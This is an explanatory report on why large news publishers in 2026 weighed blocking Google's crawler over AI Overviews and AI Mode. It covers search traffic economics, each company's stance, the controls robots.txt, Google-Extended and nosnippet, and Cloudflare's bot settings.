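# Why news publishers considered blocking Google's crawler in 2026

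## What did publishers get from Google Search, and what did AI answers change?

For about 25 years, Google Search has been one of the main ways readers reach news sites. For most of that time, publishers and Google had an informal trade in which publishers let Google copy their pages and Google sent them readers. Since May 2024, Google has also used those pages to write answers that appear above the links or instead of them. Publishers complain that fewer readers now reach their sites, and in July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that several large publishers, including USA Today Co. and People Inc., were considering whether to restrict or block Google's access.

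### The old exchange

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, finds new pages largely by following links from pages it already knows, and a site can also give Google a list of its pages. Google's guide for site owners divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Googlebot first downloads a page's text, images and video. Google's systems then work out what the page is about, check whether it duplicates another one, and may store what they learn in the index, Google's record of web pages. When somebody types a query, Google searches the index and returns a ranked list of links, usually with a snippet under each, a line or two of text that helps the reader decide whether to click.

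Publishers supply Google with content and get visits in return. Google takes no payment for crawling a site more often or ranking it higher. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, described a similar exchange in the January consultation on its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), in which publishers make their pages discoverable to Google's crawler, which lets Google present them and link back.

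When a regional newspaper reports the closure of a bridge, Googlebot fetches the article, Google indexes it, and a driver who searches for the bridge sees the headline and clicks. The newspaper can then show the driver adverts, offer a subscription, or earn a commission on something the driver buys through a link. Advertising is the dominant source of income for digital publishers, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), so many of them lose money fairly directly when they lose visits. An NPR report of July 2025, Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search*, described specialised publications with a steady base of subscribers as better insulated than sites that depend on traffic alone. But even those publications need to find new subscribers, and search is an obvious place to find them.

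Search Console, Google's free tool for search data, shows site owners their impressions, clicks and click-through rate. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* defines an impression as one showing of a link to a user. For most kinds of result, Google counts a click when the user follows a link to a page outside Google. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. A site's search referral traffic is the visits it gets through clicks in a search engine.

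Suppose the bridge article gets 1,000 impressions and 50 clicks, a click-through rate of 5%. If the newspaper earns $20 in advertising per thousand page views, and each visitor reads one page, those 50 visits bring in $1. If the click-through rate falls to 3%, the same 1,000 impressions lead to only 30 visits, and the newspaper earns 60 cents. (These figures are invented, and real advertising rates vary a lot.) The amounts are tiny for one article on one day, but a publisher's search income is the total across many articles and days.

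An impression does not necessarily mean that a user noticed a link. Google generally counts an impression for an ordinary result if it is on the current page, even if the user never scrolls down to it. For a link inside an AI answer at the top of the page, Google counts an impression only once the link is scrolled or expanded into view.

Some Google traffic reaches publishers without a search query. Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles on phones, has traditionally shown each article as a card with a title, an image and a few lines of text from the publisher's page. Tapping the card opens that page.

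Even before AI answers, many searches were "zero-click", meaning they ended without a click on any result. Google has long shown "featured snippets", passages that it extracts from a single page and places in the results with a link to the source. A reader who wanted only a date or a definition could often find it in the snippet without clicking.

### What the user sees now

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary with links, which Google places on some results pages without the user requesting it. It normally appears above the ordinary results, although Xu and colleagues sometimes found Google's own adverts above it. Google shows only part of a long summary until the user clicks "Show more". An AI Overview combines material from several pages, whereas a featured snippet quotes one, so it's harder for readers to tell whose reporting they are reading.

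Google doesn't show an AI Overview for every search. Questions trigger them far more often than short keyword searches do, and Google says it withholds them on sensitive, dangerous or rapidly evolving topics. That last category includes a lot of breaking news.

AI Mode is a conversational form of Google Search in which an AI answer replaces the usual list of links. Users can ask follow-up questions, and each new answer takes the earlier ones into account. When Google introduced AI Mode, it said the feature would show ordinary web results instead when confidence in the AI answer was low.

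Google launched AI summaries in Discover for US users in July 2025. Users saw an AI-written summary where a publication's headline used to be, next to the small logos of several publishers and a warning that AI can make mistakes (Waugh, 2025, *Google AI summaries start to roll out in Discover in US*). Android Authority had earlier reported a version with overlapping logos and a button that revealed the full list of sources. The feature began with trending lifestyle subjects such as sport and entertainment.

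### How the answer gets written

The language model behind these answers is a version of Google's Gemini, and it works closely with the search engine. Google explains the process to site owners with the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". In outline it goes like this:

1. The model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time, for instance on the best herbicides, on removing weeds without chemicals and on preventing them. Google's term for this is query fan-out.
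2. Google's ordinary ranking systems retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the index.
3. The model draws on the information in those pages to write a single response.
4. Google shows the response with links to pages that support it.

AI Mode can also draw up a plan, search, and change the plan according to the results. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* gives the example of comparing how a ring, a watch and a mat track sleep.

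A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, so AI answers and ordinary results depend on the same Googlebot crawl. But they don't always link to the same sites. In 2025, Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* described AI Overviews as backed by "top web results". When Xu and colleagues ran more than 55,000 trending queries in the spring of 2026, a substantial minority of the sites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. They infer that Google uses a separate mechanism to select sources for the summaries. Fan-out may explain part of the gap, since each extra query has its own first page of results.

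### Training and grounding

Publishers object to two uses of their pages. One is training, which means using content to build or adjust an AI model. The other is grounding, which means giving a model retrieved web pages so that it can write a particular answer from them.

A model is trained before anyone asks it a question. Training runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it until it predicts text well. The newspaper's articles leave some trace in those numbers, but the trace is spread out and hard to undo. The CMA had to deal with this when it wrote its rules on Google's use of publishers' content. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, training includes fine-tuning, the further adjustment of an existing model, and a publisher who refuses training can't make Google remove content already added to a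 model. Google had told the regulator that removal wasn't feasible.

Grounding happens when a user asks a question. A model whose training ended in the spring has no information about a bridge that closed this morning. If Google retrieves a newspaper's article about the closure and supplies it to the model, the model can write that the bridge is shut and for how long. If the newspaper withholds the article, the model can't use it in its next answer. Grounding also gives Google specific pages to link to, which training alone doesn't.

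Both uses extend beyond the search engine. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a one-page summary, covers grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini assistant, which is a separate product. It counts both composing an answer and checking its facts as grounding.

For a publisher worried about lost visits, grounding looks more pressing than fine-tuning. Google made a similar argument to the CMA, saying that fine-tuning the models behind its AI search features had no connection with the worry that AI answers replace visits. Many publishers and their trade bodies said that refusing grounding would leave a loophole, because Google could still fine-tune a model on their pages and get much of the benefit. The CMA's final decision, also titled *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), records both positions. The loophole seems narrow for breaking news, because a model would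 need constant retraining to keep up. It is wider for recipes, health explainers and other material that stays useful for years, which many news publishers depend on for search visits.

### From experiment to default

AI Overviews began in May 2023 as part of the Search Generative Experience, a trial for people who signed up through Google's Search Labs programme. Google started testing them on a subset of ordinary users in March 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. On 14 May 2024 Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president for Search, announced in *Generative AI in Search* that everyone in the United States would get them, with more countries to follow. Her post was subtitled "Let Google do the searching for you", and in it she wrote that Google would keep focusing on sending valuable traffic to publishers.

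AI Mode expanded in the same way, but faster. Google opened it in March 2025 as a Labs experiment, at first for paying subscribers. On 20 May 2025, Google began rolling it out to all US users as a tab in Search, with no sign-up (Reid, *AI in Search*, 2025). According to PPC Land (2026), it expanded to more than 40 countries in October 2025.

On 19 May 2026 Google announced a larger set of changes in *A new era for AI Search*. They included a new Search box, which Google called its biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. The box expands to fit long questions, suggests ways to phrase them, and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs as well as text. Google also connected AI Overviews to AI Mode worldwide, so a user can ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. 9to5Google reported that tapping "Show more" on the results page also leads to AI Mode. Google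 promised subscribers to its paid AI plans "information agents" that summer. These agents run in the background, watch news sites, blogs and other sources for changes on a subject the user has chosen, and send written updates.

Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul* pointed out that ordinary results stayed in place and AI Mode did not become the default. Google also announced changes that month to how links appear inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, which it said were meant to help people find relevant websites and original content (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*).

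### Why a reader may no longer need to click

A search snippet usually gave readers enough to judge a page by, but too little to replace it. An AI Overview can tell a driver everything they wanted to know, such as that a bridge is shut until Thursday and where the diversion goes. The newspaper's link is still on the screen, but the driver now needs it only to check the answer, and has little reason to do that if they trust the summary.

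Follow-up questions used to bring publishers more visits. Someone who wanted to know why the bridge had failed would have gone back to the results and opened a second article. AI Overviews now link to AI Mode, where that person can get another written answer instead. Search Console counts the follow-up as a new query and records new impressions for the sites Google cites. One publisher's head of search optimisation told Digiday that it "just isn't necessary to click out as often, if at all". Someone using an information agent may not look at a results page at all. In Discover, a headline had to make people curious enough to tap, but the summary may now satisfy their curiosity before they do.

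The effect presumably depends on what the reader wants. An AI answer can give a score, a date or a closing time in a sentence. An investigation or a columnist's argument loses much more in a summary, and people who want that kind of writing still have to go to the publisher.

Google tells publishers that people search more when they have AI features. In principle, more searches could make up for a lower click-through rate, because clicks are impressions multiplied by the click-through rate. In the bridge example, at a click-through rate of 3%, the newspaper would need about 1,670 impressions, two-thirds more than before, to get back its original 50 visits. Finding out whether a publisher has lost readers therefore requires counting its visits as well as measuring its click-through rate.

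Google and its critics also disagree about what publishers agreed to when they let it crawl their sites, which traffic figures can't settle. Corint Media, a German rights organisation for press publishers, and Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, argued to the CMA that publishers had let Google crawl their work only to display it in search results and link to it, and that AI answers go beyond that permission. Danielle Coffey, who leads the News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, told NPR that Google was using publishers' own content to compete with them. Google told the CMA that Search is one integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as a single experience within it. On that view, an AI answer is a new form of search result, and a publisher that wants to be in Search has little ground for objecting to it.

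## Which publishers said they might block Google, and what have they done since?

Some publishers have begun to question whether they want to be in Google Search at all. On 21 July 2026, Alexandra Bruell reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers* that USA Today Co., Politico, The Economist, People Inc. and Reuters were evaluating "how, or even if," they would continue to work with Google. She also reported that the message board Reddit had discussed ending Google's access to its content for AI use.

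The idea had been in the trade press for a couple of weeks before Bruell's article. Adweek had reported that publishers were considering leaving Google Search, according to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare pressures Google over AI crawling*. Bruell's article added comments from several named executives about their own companies.

The story lost some detail as it spread. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) quoted the companies' positions accurately, but its headline fits only some of them. Slashdot's *Top Online Sites Debate Cutting Off Google's Crawlers*, a repost of Futurism's version, had much the same problem. TechSpot repeated Semrush search traffic figures that the Journal corrected a day after publication.

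### What each company was considering

People use "blocking Google" to mean several measures. A full block refuses Googlebot altogether, usually through robots.txt, a public file that sets out which crawlers may fetch which pages. The site would give up its place in ordinary search results as well as in AI answers. A limit on AI use would let Google list the publisher's pages in its results, but not write answers from them or train models on them. A login wall makes readers register or sign in before an article opens. It keeps out any crawler that can't log in, and puts off readers who don't want to register.

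The six companies had different measures in mind:

| Company | What it was considering in July 2026 | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | A full block, if search activity kept falling | Mike Reed, chief executive |
| People Inc. | A full block | Neil Vogel, chief executive |
| Reuters | A full block, for its consumer news site only | The company, and its president, Paul Bascobert |
| Politico | Limits on Google's and other bots' access to free articles, perhaps through a login wall | Unnamed people familiar with staff discussions |
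| The Economist | Something short of leaving Google | Josh Muncke, vice president of generative AI |
| Reddit | An end to Google's use of its content for AI | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

Only Reed and Vogel openly threatened to remove a whole company from Google. Reuters could consider removing one site because, like Politico, it earns much of its money by selling to other businesses. The reports about Politico and Reddit come from unnamed sources and describe internal talks. Companies often hold such talks without acting on them.

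In response, a Google spokesman said that its AI search features "send billions of clicks to the web every week" and that website owners have "clear controls", according to PPC Land. The clicks figure doesn't really address the complaint, because publishers want to know how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI answers and how many of the billions went to news sites.

Google had said in June that it would comply with a UK ruling that lets publishers refuse AI features without losing their place in ordinary search results. It planned to test the controls in the UK and then extend them worldwide, but gave no timetable, so in July American publishers still did not know when they could refuse AI answers alone. Google also pointed to measures more favourable to publishers, including a programme that pays more than 200 of them for access to their content for AI use.

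### No full block by early December 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had reported a full block by a large publisher. Digiday's *Media Briefing* of 30 July found that many publishers were considering one but none had done so, and predicted that they probably wouldn't. Digiday's *The case for and against turning off Google crawlers*, a podcast from some time after the August results, found the same.

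Since then, the main evidence that these publishers have not fully blocked Google is the absence of news about it. That absence is informative because a full block would be hard to hide. Anyone can read a site's robots.txt file, and many consultants monitor Google's search results. They would presumably notice if USA Today disappeared from them.

In Digiday's July briefing, an executive at a large company with many titles said they would cut Google off tomorrow if it were up to them, but that the risks weren't worth it. An executive at a company with a single title said the company still got a good amount of traffic from Google and wasn't in a position to leave. Others had started to model their businesses without Google's traffic, which takes little effort and doesn't commit them to blocking Google.

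### USA Today Co.

Reed was talking about leaving Google before Bruell's article appeared. At the Cannes advertising festival in June, he told The Rebooting, a newsletter on the media business, that Google's traditional search model was "dead". He hoped to find enough other traffic within a year to leave Google. According to PPC Land, Adweek reported on 8 July that USA Today Co. would leave Google's results in six to twelve months, or between January and July 2027. Reed told the Journal that the company would turn off Google's access if the decline in search activity continued, but he didn't give a date.

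On 6 August, an analyst asked Reed about it on the company's results call. He said the day was getting closer and might be "nine months, 12 months, 15 months" away. That would be between May and November 2027, about four months later than the period Adweek had reported. Reed prefaced the forecast with "I don't know", so the shift probably means little.

Neither period had begun by December 2026, so the company hasn't missed a deadline of its own.

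Reed also said on the August call that he would prefer a licensing deal that kept the company's articles in both ordinary results and AI summaries. He would block Google first if that was what it took to get a deal, PPC Land reported. This suggests the block was more a bargaining tactic than a plan to operate without Google.

His search staff were still trying to win more Google traffic. Zack Zerndt, the company's director of search product, told Digiday earlier in the summer that his team was looking for places in the search results that other publishers were leaving. Search brought nearly 65% of the 97 million page views for the company's World Cup coverage.

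By November the decline had paused on one measure. *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reported that search traffic in the third quarter was lower than a year earlier but no lower than in the second quarter. Unique visitors rose from 158 million to 161 million. Reed didn't say which comparison he had in mind, so it's unclear whether his condition has been met. The steady traffic also makes it very unlikely that the company blocked Googlebot across its sites before October.

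Although traffic was steadier, the company's revenue from indirect advertising, which includes automated ad sales and sponsored links to other sites, fell 32% from a year earlier. The company lowered its revenue forecast for the year. Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* reported savings that, according to Griffin, include job cuts. Reed expected to announce one or two AI licensing deals before the end of the year, but acknowledged that such deals had slowed across the industry.

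### People Inc.

People Inc. owns People, Allrecipes, Investopedia and dozens of other titles. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 Vogel did not think blocking Google was financially viable, because it still brought more than a quarter of the company's visits by some counts. By the following summer the company was blocking all bots except Google's by default. It uses tools from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites and can block bots before they reach a page. In July 2026 Vogel told the Journal that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table".

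Two weeks later, on a results call, he made a block sound much less imminent. Tobitt (2026), in *People Inc not blocking Google ‘at the moment’*, quoted him as saying that the company was "clearly not turning this off now", though a block remained "a tool that we can use". Digiday's *People Inc. CEO* attributed the decision to the referral traffic the company would lose, and VideoWeek (2026) likewise reported that blocking didn't yet make economic sense. His two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first could easily have expected a block within weeks.

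Reed said he would act if search kept declining, while Vogel is waiting until search no longer contributes much to People Inc.'s value. Vogel told analysts in August that the company was nearly at that point, "but we're not there yet", according to Digiday's mid-August *Media Briefing*.

People Inc.'s main sites had 1.61 billion visits in the third quarter, down from 2.17 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). The company attributed the fall mainly to AI search and similar ways of finding content. Its digital revenue still rose 2%, because licensing revenue grew 49% to $52.7 million while digital advertising fell 8%. It is cutting 195 jobs and hopes to grow through video series, events, apps and more licensing.

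Some of this business barely involves the company's websites. InStyle, one of its magazines, has brought in sponsorship worth as much as $700,000 for "The Intern", a social video series, according to Digiday's *As Google traffic ebbs, some publishers see social platforms as real revenue*. Revenue that doesn't depend on website visits grew from 39% of People Inc.'s digital revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 43% a year later. As that share grows, blocking Google would put less of the company's income at risk.

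### Reuters, Politico, The Economist and Reddit

Reuters described its thinking as routine, in much milder terms than Reed's "enough is enough". Phil Andraos, who manages its digital business, told Digiday in late July that the company was "continuously evaluating this trade-off" and that the same economic question arises with any bot. He said a publisher that relies heavily on search traffic will tend to allow Google's crawler, while others may decide differently.

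A login wall might have been a large change for Politico. Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, listed it among a handful of publishers that allowed all 11 AI crawlers in its review, while Business Insider, also owned by Axel Springer, blocked every one. The review is undated and covers AI crawlers, so it doesn't show how either site treats Googlebot. Axel Springer restricted Google's access in 2014, hoping to get licensing fees, but backed down within two weeks when its traffic crashed. Neither Reuters nor Politico appears to have announced a decision since July.

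Muncke said that leaving Google wasn't part of the discussion at The Economist. He told the Journal that traffic can be "choppy and declining, but traffic is still traffic".

Reddit isn't a news publisher, and Google already pays it for AI training under a contract that the two companies were negotiating to renew. Investors seemed to dislike the idea of a break with Google. Reddit's shares fell as much as 5.8% before the market opened after the Journal's story, TechSpot reported. They then fell 21% when Reddit published results without any new AI licensing agreements, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Shareholders apparently want Reddit to sell more access to AI companies, so it would be awkward for its executives to withdraw access from Google, the biggest one they deal with.

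### What publishers do instead

Most large publishers have responded to falling search traffic by trying to depend on it less. Subscriptions are the most established way to do that. At Dow Jones, the News Corp division that publishes The Wall Street Journal, circulation and subscriptions brought in about 81% of revenue in the year to June 2026, compared with 17% from advertising. The Journal recently raised its monthly digital price for new customers from $39.99 to $44.99. Few publishers can copy Dow Jones, because most don't already have millions of paying subscribers.

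Other publishers are reorganising to focus on returning readers. Guaglione (2026) reported in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero* that The Verge now puts loyal readers ahead of traffic and page views. "Google Zero" is the industry's name for a future in which Google sends publishers no visitors. USA Today Co. is building an audience team of 23 to 30 people, according to Digiday, and has invested in newsletters and social media.

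The New York Times is spending heavily on video. Its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said video was still playing a minor role in advertising growth. Ziff Davis, another large digital publisher, gets income from apps, email, subscriptions and licensing. Its chief executive said its advertising revenue had fallen less than its web traffic. BuzzFeed has instead cut 35% of its staff and plans to rely more on contributors, so that its spending falls when its traffic does.

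Some publishers now offer their own AI answers. USA Today Co. built a tool called DeeperDive with the advertising company Taboola, and readers have asked it more than 50 million questions since September 2025. Reed said that readers stayed longer on pages with the tool and that those pages earned more advertising revenue per visit, but he gave no figures. The New York Post's publisher is also launching a chatbot.

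Time has gone furthest in treating bots as an audience. Mark Howard, its chief operating officer, told the Journal that the magazine now has "two audiences". Time puts text advertisements that human readers never see in versions of its pages written in markdown, a plain text format that software can read easily. Advertisers hope that AI Overviews and chatbots will repeat the message in their answers.

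This approach depends on crawlers continuing to visit, which a block is meant to stop. It also depends on AI companies allowing it. Less than two weeks after Digiday first reported on the advertisements, the AI search company Perplexity confirmed that it had stopped them from influencing its search index and called them "deceptive".

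## Why did refusing Google's AI answers mean leaving Google Search?

In July 2026, most publishers had no way to take their articles out of Google's AI answers and keep their ordinary search listings intact. Google was only beginning to test its AI opt-out in the UK. Other publishers could block Googlebot, but that meant giving up search results too. They could stay in Google Search by using an older setting called nosnippet, which kept an article's text out of AI answers but also removed the description under its link, leaving a much weaker listing.

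### One crawl, two kinds of result

Suppose the regional newspaper publishes its story about the closed bridge. Googlebot checks the newspaper's robots.txt, finds no rule blocking it, and downloads the article. Google then indexes the text, along with any instructions in the page's code. When a driver asks whether the bridge is open, Google can use the same download for the snippet in an ordinary result and as a source for an AI Overview.

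Google tells site owners that it may reuse crawled data to avoid repeat requests. This spares a newspaper's servers some work. But if the newspaper blocks Googlebot, it loses both its search listing and its place in the AI answers.

Google defended this arrangement by defining AI as part of Search. Google's *AI features and your website*, as it stood in July, called AI "integral to how Search functions" and therefore gave robots.txt rules for Googlebot as the control for site owners, meaning that a publisher that didn't like the AI answers could stop the crawl. But Google doesn't have to treat search results and AI answers alike just because they share a crawl. It can attach a restriction to a page in the index and apply it when it assembles an answer. Nosnippet already worked that way, and so does the AI opt-out.

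Publishers had an easier choice with other AI companies. Engadget's *Online publishers face a dilemma* quoted Kyle Wiens, chief executive of the repair site iFixit, as saying in 2024 that he could block Anthropic's crawler without harming the business, but that iFixit would lose traffic and customers if he blocked Googlebot. Crawler separation, a proposed rule that Google use different crawlers for search and for AI, would give him a similar choice with Google.

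### What the older controls stop

A robots.txt file consists of groups of lines. Each group names a crawler and lists the paths it may not fetch. A full block takes two lines:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the root of the site, so the rule covers every page. To refuse Google-Extended alone, a publisher writes:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

These look almost the same but have very different effects, because Google-Extended isn't a crawler. Google fetches pages with its existing crawlers and treats the label as an instruction about how it may use them, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Bot (Token) Does Not Affect Google Search* (2024) explained. The label covers training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses that build on its models. It doesn't affect whether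 a site appears in Search or how it ranks. Search Engine Journal pointed out in June 2026 that a newspaper's work could still appear in AI Overviews even if it refused Google-Extended.

The next three controls in the table, noindex, nosnippet and max-snippet, are instructions that a publisher puts in a page's code or sends with the page. A login wall or firewall instead acts on the crawler's request for the page.

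| Control | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Googlebot reading the site, and so the use of newly crawled text in results and AI answers | A bare link in search results |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini assistant and Vertex AI | Ordinary results, AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| noindex | The page appearing in ordinary results or AI answers | Googlebot's visits, which Google needs in order to read the instruction |
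| nosnippet | The text under the link, and direct use of the page's text in AI answers | The headline, the link and possibly a thumbnail image |
| max-snippet | Use of text beyond a set number of characters, in snippets and AI answers | Use of text within the limit, or of content the publisher has separately licensed to Google |
| Login wall | Any crawler that can't log in from reading the article | Use of whatever the publisher leaves outside the wall |
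| Firewall block | Requests from the bots it targets, whether or not they obey robots.txt | Bots that it doesn't recognise |

The nosnippet rule came closest to what publishers wanted. According to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*, it keeps a page's content from being a "direct input" for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The article can still appear in ordinary results, and a Google spokesperson told Engadget that Google still reads the whole article for ranking.

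Without the snippet, though, readers see only a headline. GSQi, a search consultancy, described such a listing as awkward and expected it to get fewer clicks. In 2019, Google reported that it had experimented with cutting news results down to little more than links and headlines. Every version substantially reduced traffic to news publishers. *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025) recalled that even a moderate version, which kept titles, web addresses and video thumbnails, cut their traffic by 45%.

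Google used those figures to criticise legislation meant to support journalism, so it had a reason to emphasise them. They also measure the effect of a change to news results in general. A newspaper that adopted nosnippet alone would show only a headline next to rivals' full descriptions, and might lose more than 45%.

The effect on Discover, which matters to news sites that get a lot of traffic from it, is less clear. Google's specification says only that nosnippet removes the text preview in Discover. Engadget reported, after a correction from Google, that keeping a whole article out of AI Overviews also kept it out of Discover.

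Max-snippet limits how much text Google can use, but it doesn't protect short facts. If the newspaper allows 150 characters, Google can still use "The old bridge is shut until Thursday. Drivers should use Mill Road," which is all most drivers want to know. A related instruction, data-nosnippet, hides chosen passages, so the newspaper could leave its opening paragraph visible and withhold the rest. This probably works better for a long investigation than for a bridge closure. Even inside a hidden passage, Google can still use structured data, the labelled facts that many publishers add to a page for search engines.

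### Why a barred page can still be listed

A site that fully blocks Google through robots.txt may still appear in search results, because Google can learn that a page exists without fetching it. If a local radio station links to the bridge article with the words "Old bridge shut", Google can index the article's address from that link. It may then show the address, and perhaps the wording of the link, without a description, according to Google's *Introduction to robots.txt*.

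*Google Explains Why URLs Blocked By Robots.txt Can Still Be Indexed* (Montti, 2026) describes a case in which Search Console listed 51,000 addresses as indexed despite a robots.txt block. Google said this wasn't necessarily a problem.

Adding noindex to a page that robots.txt already blocks doesn't work, because Google has to crawl the page to read the noindex instruction. A publisher that wants its pages completely removed from Google Search must therefore let Googlebot crawl them and read noindex, or put them behind a password. Changes to these page-level settings take effect only after Google crawls the page again, which Google warns may take several days to several months.

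A robots.txt block leaves only a bare listing for the article in ordinary search results. The listing gives Google no article text to base an answer on, so the block does keep the newspaper's own text out of AI Overviews.

Robots.txt works only on crawlers that obey it. Google says its common crawlers always obey it when crawling automatically. To block bots that ignore it, a publisher needs a login wall or a firewall.

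### The choices Google considered in 2024

Google had discussed giving publishers more control before it launched AI Overviews to the American public. The evidence is a set of slides, Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), which became public in May 2025 as an exhibit in the US government's search monopoly case. ("SGE" refers to the trial version of AI Overviews.) Chetna Bindra, a director of product management, prepared the slides, and the version shown in court dates from 12 April 2024. They set out six options:

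1. Change nothing. Publishers who objected could leave the index.
2. Add no new controls, but tell publishers that nosnippet limits more than display.
3. Let publishers exclude parts of a page from indexing, training and display.
4. Let publishers stay out of features that answer a query directly, and keep their snippets and ranking.
5. Let publishers refuse display in AI search features, while Google still trained on their content.
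6. Let publishers refuse grounding in AI search features.

The option to refuse grounding is roughly what publishers were still asking for two years later. Tobitt reported that the slides labelled this option a "hard red line" and changing nothing "likely unstable". The slides recommended repositioning nosnippet, at least as a temporary measure.

The slides also recommended that Google "silently update", with "no public announcement". It should not tell publishers that nosnippet opted them out of training, because that would raise awkward distinctions between its models. The slides also advised against mentioning grounding, because it was "evolving into a space for monetization", though a note said there might be some flexibility on this.

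Google told Bloomberg that the document was an early list of options and didn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions, according to NDTV's syndicated copy of Bloomberg's report, *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*. But Google's later actions look a lot like the recommendation. In November 2024 Matt Rogerson, the Financial Times's director of global public policy, complained that publishers had to choose between becoming invisible in Search and letting Google take their work for AI, and Google replied that they could use nosnippet.

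The slides are good evidence that Google knew of other options and preferred not to offer them, but weaker evidence of why. The remark about monetisation explains why staff shouldn't describe nosnippet as a way out of grounding, but it's unclear whether it also explains the red line.

Google offered a technical reason at the trial. The Justice Department had proposed letting publishers refuse training separately for each AI model and product. Reid, the head of Search, testified on 6 May 2025 that this would require a separate model for every AI feature on the results page, with many more chips and much more complexity. If a newspaper allowed its articles to train one feature but not another, the two features couldn't share a model.

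This is a serious objection to separate training opt-outs, but a much weaker one to an opt-out from grounding. Google can use the same model and leave an article out of the material it retrieves, as it already did for pages with nosnippet.

Another witness, Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, testified on 2 May that the training opt-out covered DeepMind's work but not AI training for search. When a government lawyer asked whether the search organisation could take a Gemini model and train it on data that publishers had opted out, Collins replied, "Correct – for use in search." Publishers' refusals had removed 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from DeepMind's training data, according to The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs*, but the search team could still use that content.

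Google's guidance has since changed, or at least become clearer. PPC Land reported that Google now tells site owners who want to limit training of the models that generate its AI search answers to use Google-Extended.

### How a network company could cause a full block

In the summer of 2026, publishers also risked blocking Google by accident through the settings of Cloudflare, the network company whose tools People Inc. uses against bots. On 1 July, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate settings for three kinds of AI traffic: search crawlers, training crawlers, and agents that act for a user in real time. From 15 September, new domains would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with adverts but still allow search crawlers. Cloudflare reasoned that an advert shows the owner wants a person to see the page.

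Googlebot didn't quite fit this scheme because it collects pages for both search and training. Cloudflare planned to apply the stricter setting to such crawlers. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* named Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot as crawlers a training block would shut out. The plan also covered customers using the older "Block AI bots" option, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*. They could opt out before the deadline, but a newspaper that had turned on that option years earlier and missed the announcement might have dropped out of Google Search unintentionally.

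Cloudflare's planned Googlebot block could have affected many sites. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% refuse search crawlers. Nearly all the sites that refused training therefore still wanted to appear in search.

On 4 August, in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites*, Montti (2026) relayed a claim that Cloudflare's settings were already keeping Googlebot out, though he called the report anecdotal. It came six weeks before the new rules were due, so if the settings did block Googlebot, the planned change presumably wasn't the cause.

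Cloudflare abandoned the plan before it took effect. On 15 September, the day the new defaults were due, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let sites refuse AI training while staying in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Existing training blocks now become a rule in robots.txt, so Googlebot can still fetch pages for Search. According to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, but Microsoft's Bing did not yet support the robots.txt rule. Microsoft plans to add support from early 2027.

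A publisher can still make the same mistake with other tools. In November, Google warned site owners against turning on blanket bot protection when they move to a content delivery network (CDN) and see a surge in crawling. Doing so can block Googlebot and cause pages to drop out of Search, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google says CDN bot blocks can drop products from Shopping and ads*. Google advised site owners to let its verified crawlers through.

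Because Cloudflare changed its plan, refusing AI training no longer threatened a site's place in Search. The change did not help publishers that objected to AI Overviews, because Google could still use any eligible page that Googlebot had fetched as a source for them.

### One training rule for several companies

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that it would recognise a single robots.txt rule against AI training. Until then, a publisher had to write separate rules for each company and keep up with new crawler names. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Anthropic has also started building support.

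The draft gives this example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

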